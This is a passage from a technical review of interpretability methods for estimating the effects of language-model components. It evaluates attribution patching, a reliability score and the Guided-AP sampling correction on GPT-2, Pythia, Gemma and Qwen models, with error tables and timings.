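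The score detects unreliable estimates better than it measures their error. For example, AtP estimates the effect of one GPT-2 attention head at 0.174, which ranks the head 27th instead of 7th. The curvature term raises the estimate to 0.404, giving a score of 0.230 ÷ 0.174 = 1.32. This correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, but the exact effect is 0.765, so the actual error is 3.4 times the estimate.

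Zhang and Wang tested how well the score detects bad estimates, defined as those with relative errors above 50%, using 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (recall), and 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). These figures imply that the threshold caught about 520 of roughly 580 bad estimates and raised about 920 false alarms.

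The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Zhang and Wang also divided the components into quarters by the size of the change in activation, and separately by the size of the exact effect. Outside the lowest quarter, the area was above 0.97 for every model. So many of the score's mistakes seem to involve small changes or small effects, where a ratio is unstable and an error usually matters less.

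Zhang and Wang also report that, on the names task with GPT-2, correcting only the heads flagged at a threshold of 0.1 captured 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation. But the score used to flag heads contains the curvature term, so scoring every head requires an HVP for each one. After that, the correction takes only one addition per head. Zhang and Wang do not say whether they counted the computation for the scores, and the 28% appears to cover only the flagged heads. With the scores included, the selective method takes at least as much computation as the full correction and gives up 3% of the improvement.

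Their timings for circuits have the same problem. Their estimate of 1.9 seconds for selective correction on GPT-2 is the time for edge attribution patching plus a small amount for the flagged edges. It does not appear to include the time needed to compute the scores.

A threshold of 0.3 also loses much more of the improvement. In a separate test, it flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B, and correcting them reduced the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1%, respectively. The median is a poor measure of selective correction, because repairing a few very bad estimates barely changes it. Still, the difference between 7.0% and 40% flagged in Pythia-410M shows that the right threshold depends on which components we test.

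### Correcting the rest from a small sample

Guided-AP, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang introduced in October 2026, uses exact measurements to correct the components it doesn't measure. Each patch reveals the error in one estimate. If the errors on a prompt tend to have the same sign, a small sample of them can show how far to shift all the other estimates. The method has five steps:

1. Run AtP to get an estimate for every component.
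2. Sort the components by the absolute size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw the same number at random from each.
3. Patch this sample and find the median error, where the error is the exact effect minus the estimate.
4. Patch the components with the largest estimates outside the sample until the budget runs out.
5. Add the median error to every estimate that remains unmeasured.

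The median is useful because a few components have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median is 0.02 but the mean is about 0.20, and correcting by the mean would make most of the other estimates worse. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested.

The sample also has to be random. Shifting the remaining estimates by the median error of the components with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of the nine combinations and nearly doubled it on the names task with Gemma-2-9B.

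Sampling leaves fewer patches for the largest estimates, so the net gain is:

benefit of the best possible shift − loss from estimating the shift − error that the diverted patches would have removed

On Gemma-2-9B, a sample of 64 kept 96% to 97% of the best shift's benefit. On a subject-verb agreement task, diverting those patches increased the error by only 1.4 percentage points, while the net gain was about 20%.

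The table shows how much Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error for neurons, compared with patching the neurons with the largest estimates for the same running time. Guided-AP used 256 exact measurements per layer.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Names | Facts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

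The improvement is consistent, though the result for names on the largest model comes from only ten prompts. Numerical precision also matters when most effects are tiny. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang recalculated the exact effects with a more precise final step, the gains on Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%. When Guided-AP also used the more precise measurements, the gains rose to between 16% and 25%.

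### A budget for 14,336 neurons

Suppose we want the effect of every neuron in one layer of Gemma-2-9B on one prompt, but have enough compute to measure only 256 of them exactly, or 1.8% of the layer. We patch eight neurons from each of the eight groups of 1,792, for a sample of 64, then patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among the rest. We shift the estimates for the other 14,080 neurons by the same amount.

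Zhang, Zheng and Wang compared this plan with the alternatives on 30 prompts per task. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects, and the time is for one layer.

| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds | Facts: error | Facts: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP alone | 1.47% | 0.29 | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Patch the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 | 1.73% | 1.29 |
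| One HVP each for the 256 largest | 1.32% | 18.69 | 1.76% | 18.70 |
| Five HVP steps each for the 256 largest | 1.31% | 169.23 | 1.76% | 169.15 |
| IG, eight points each for the 256 largest | 1.31% | 147.10 | 1.76% | 146.56 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Patch every neuron | 0 | 125.24 | 0 | 53.43 |

Guided-AP had a lower error than HVPs and IG and took much less time. Most of the error with HVPs and IG was in the 14,080 estimates they left unchanged. Even perfect corrections to the other estimates would have left the total error at about the level reached by patching the neurons with the largest estimates, so this is not evidence that HVPs and IG corrected their neurons badly.

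The running times are a stronger argument against HVPs and IG. Running five HVP steps or eight IG points for 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. At the rate in the table, computing one HVP per neuron for all of them would take about 17 minutes, compared with about two minutes for exact patching on the names task.

The best plan also depends on the accuracy we need. In the larger test with 100 prompts per task, Guided-AP brought the error on names below 1% in 2.1 seconds per layer. Patching from the top of the ranking took 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds to do the same. For verb agreement, it took 32 patches and 0.4 seconds, about a third as long as Guided-AP. On facts, Guided-AP reduced the error only to 1.2%, while patching from the top reached 1% after 5,664 patches and 21.8 seconds.

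This extra work is unnecessary for many purposes. AtP's total error was already below 2% in this comparison, and in the larger test, Guided-AP and patching from the top both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is worth using when we need accurate sizes for thousands of small effects, but we don't need it just to list the largest ones.

### Learning errors across prompts

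A component's error also tends to recur on other prompts from the same task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang used this pattern in a second version of Guided-AP. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then used the errors to choose which heads to patch on later prompts and to correct each head's average effect.

The size of an error matters for choosing what to patch, while correcting an average also requires the sign. For example, if a head's error is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, its average error is zero, so no fixed correction helps. But patching the head on any one prompt still removes an error of size 1.

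The correction reduced the error in average effects on the facts task by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any new patches on the analysed prompts. On the names task, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.1, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.3 leaves one of 0.2.

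Zhang, Zheng and Wang attribute the failure to how they chose the measurements. They patched heads on the prompts where the estimates were largest, and the errors there may not resemble those on other prompts. The measurements also covered only 163 of the model's 784 heads.

They also tried replacing the exact measurements with the random curvature probes described earlier, using 400 HVPs per task. With all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the noise in a single probe was typically 77 times as large as the curvature it was meant to measure. On facts, the probes reduced the error in average effects by about 46%, much less than exact measurements did. But the probes were better for choosing which heads to patch. With 128 patches per prompt, they reduced the error on facts by 31% to 35% compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates, while choosing heads by exact measurements made almost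 no difference. This comparison includes the computation used for learning, spread over 10,000 prompts.

The initial measurements are worthwhile only in long analyses. Where learning which heads to patch helped at all, Zhang, Zheng and Wang project that it would take 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, with 16 patches per prompt, to make up for the computation used in the initial measurements. For correcting averages, they project about 500 to 2,700 prompts. With 100 prompts, it was always better to use that computation to patch more of the largest estimates. Each evaluation used only 100 prompts, so the results for longer analyses are projections from the measured computation and errors.

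### Choosing a method and checking it

1. Time a batch of patches and multiply by the number of components and prompts. If the total fits the budget, patch everything. If patching the leading components together has a very different effect from the sum of their separate effects, exact single effects will not explain the behaviour, and we need to test groups.
2. To find the largest effects, rank the components by AtP, with the query-key fix for queries and keys, and patch from the top. The ranking has failed if large effects keep appearing far down the list, or if the random-subset test can't rule out missed effects big enough to matter.
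3. To measure the sizes of all the effects on one prompt, use Guided-AP, with about a quarter of the patches as a random sample. Calculate the median error from half the sample and check whether it improves the estimates in the other half. If it doesn't, leave out the shift and patch more of the largest estimates.
4. To analyse thousands of prompts from one task, choose a set of heads and measure each on a random selection of prompts. Then test the correction on new prompts, and drop it for any head whose average error increases.
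5. Save single-component HVPs and IG for studying why an estimate is wrong, or for dividing a component's effect among its parts, since a patch gives only the total. If one HVP step and five steps give clearly different answers, the single step is unreliable. If the five-step estimate also disagrees with an exact patch, check that both calculations make the same change to the model.
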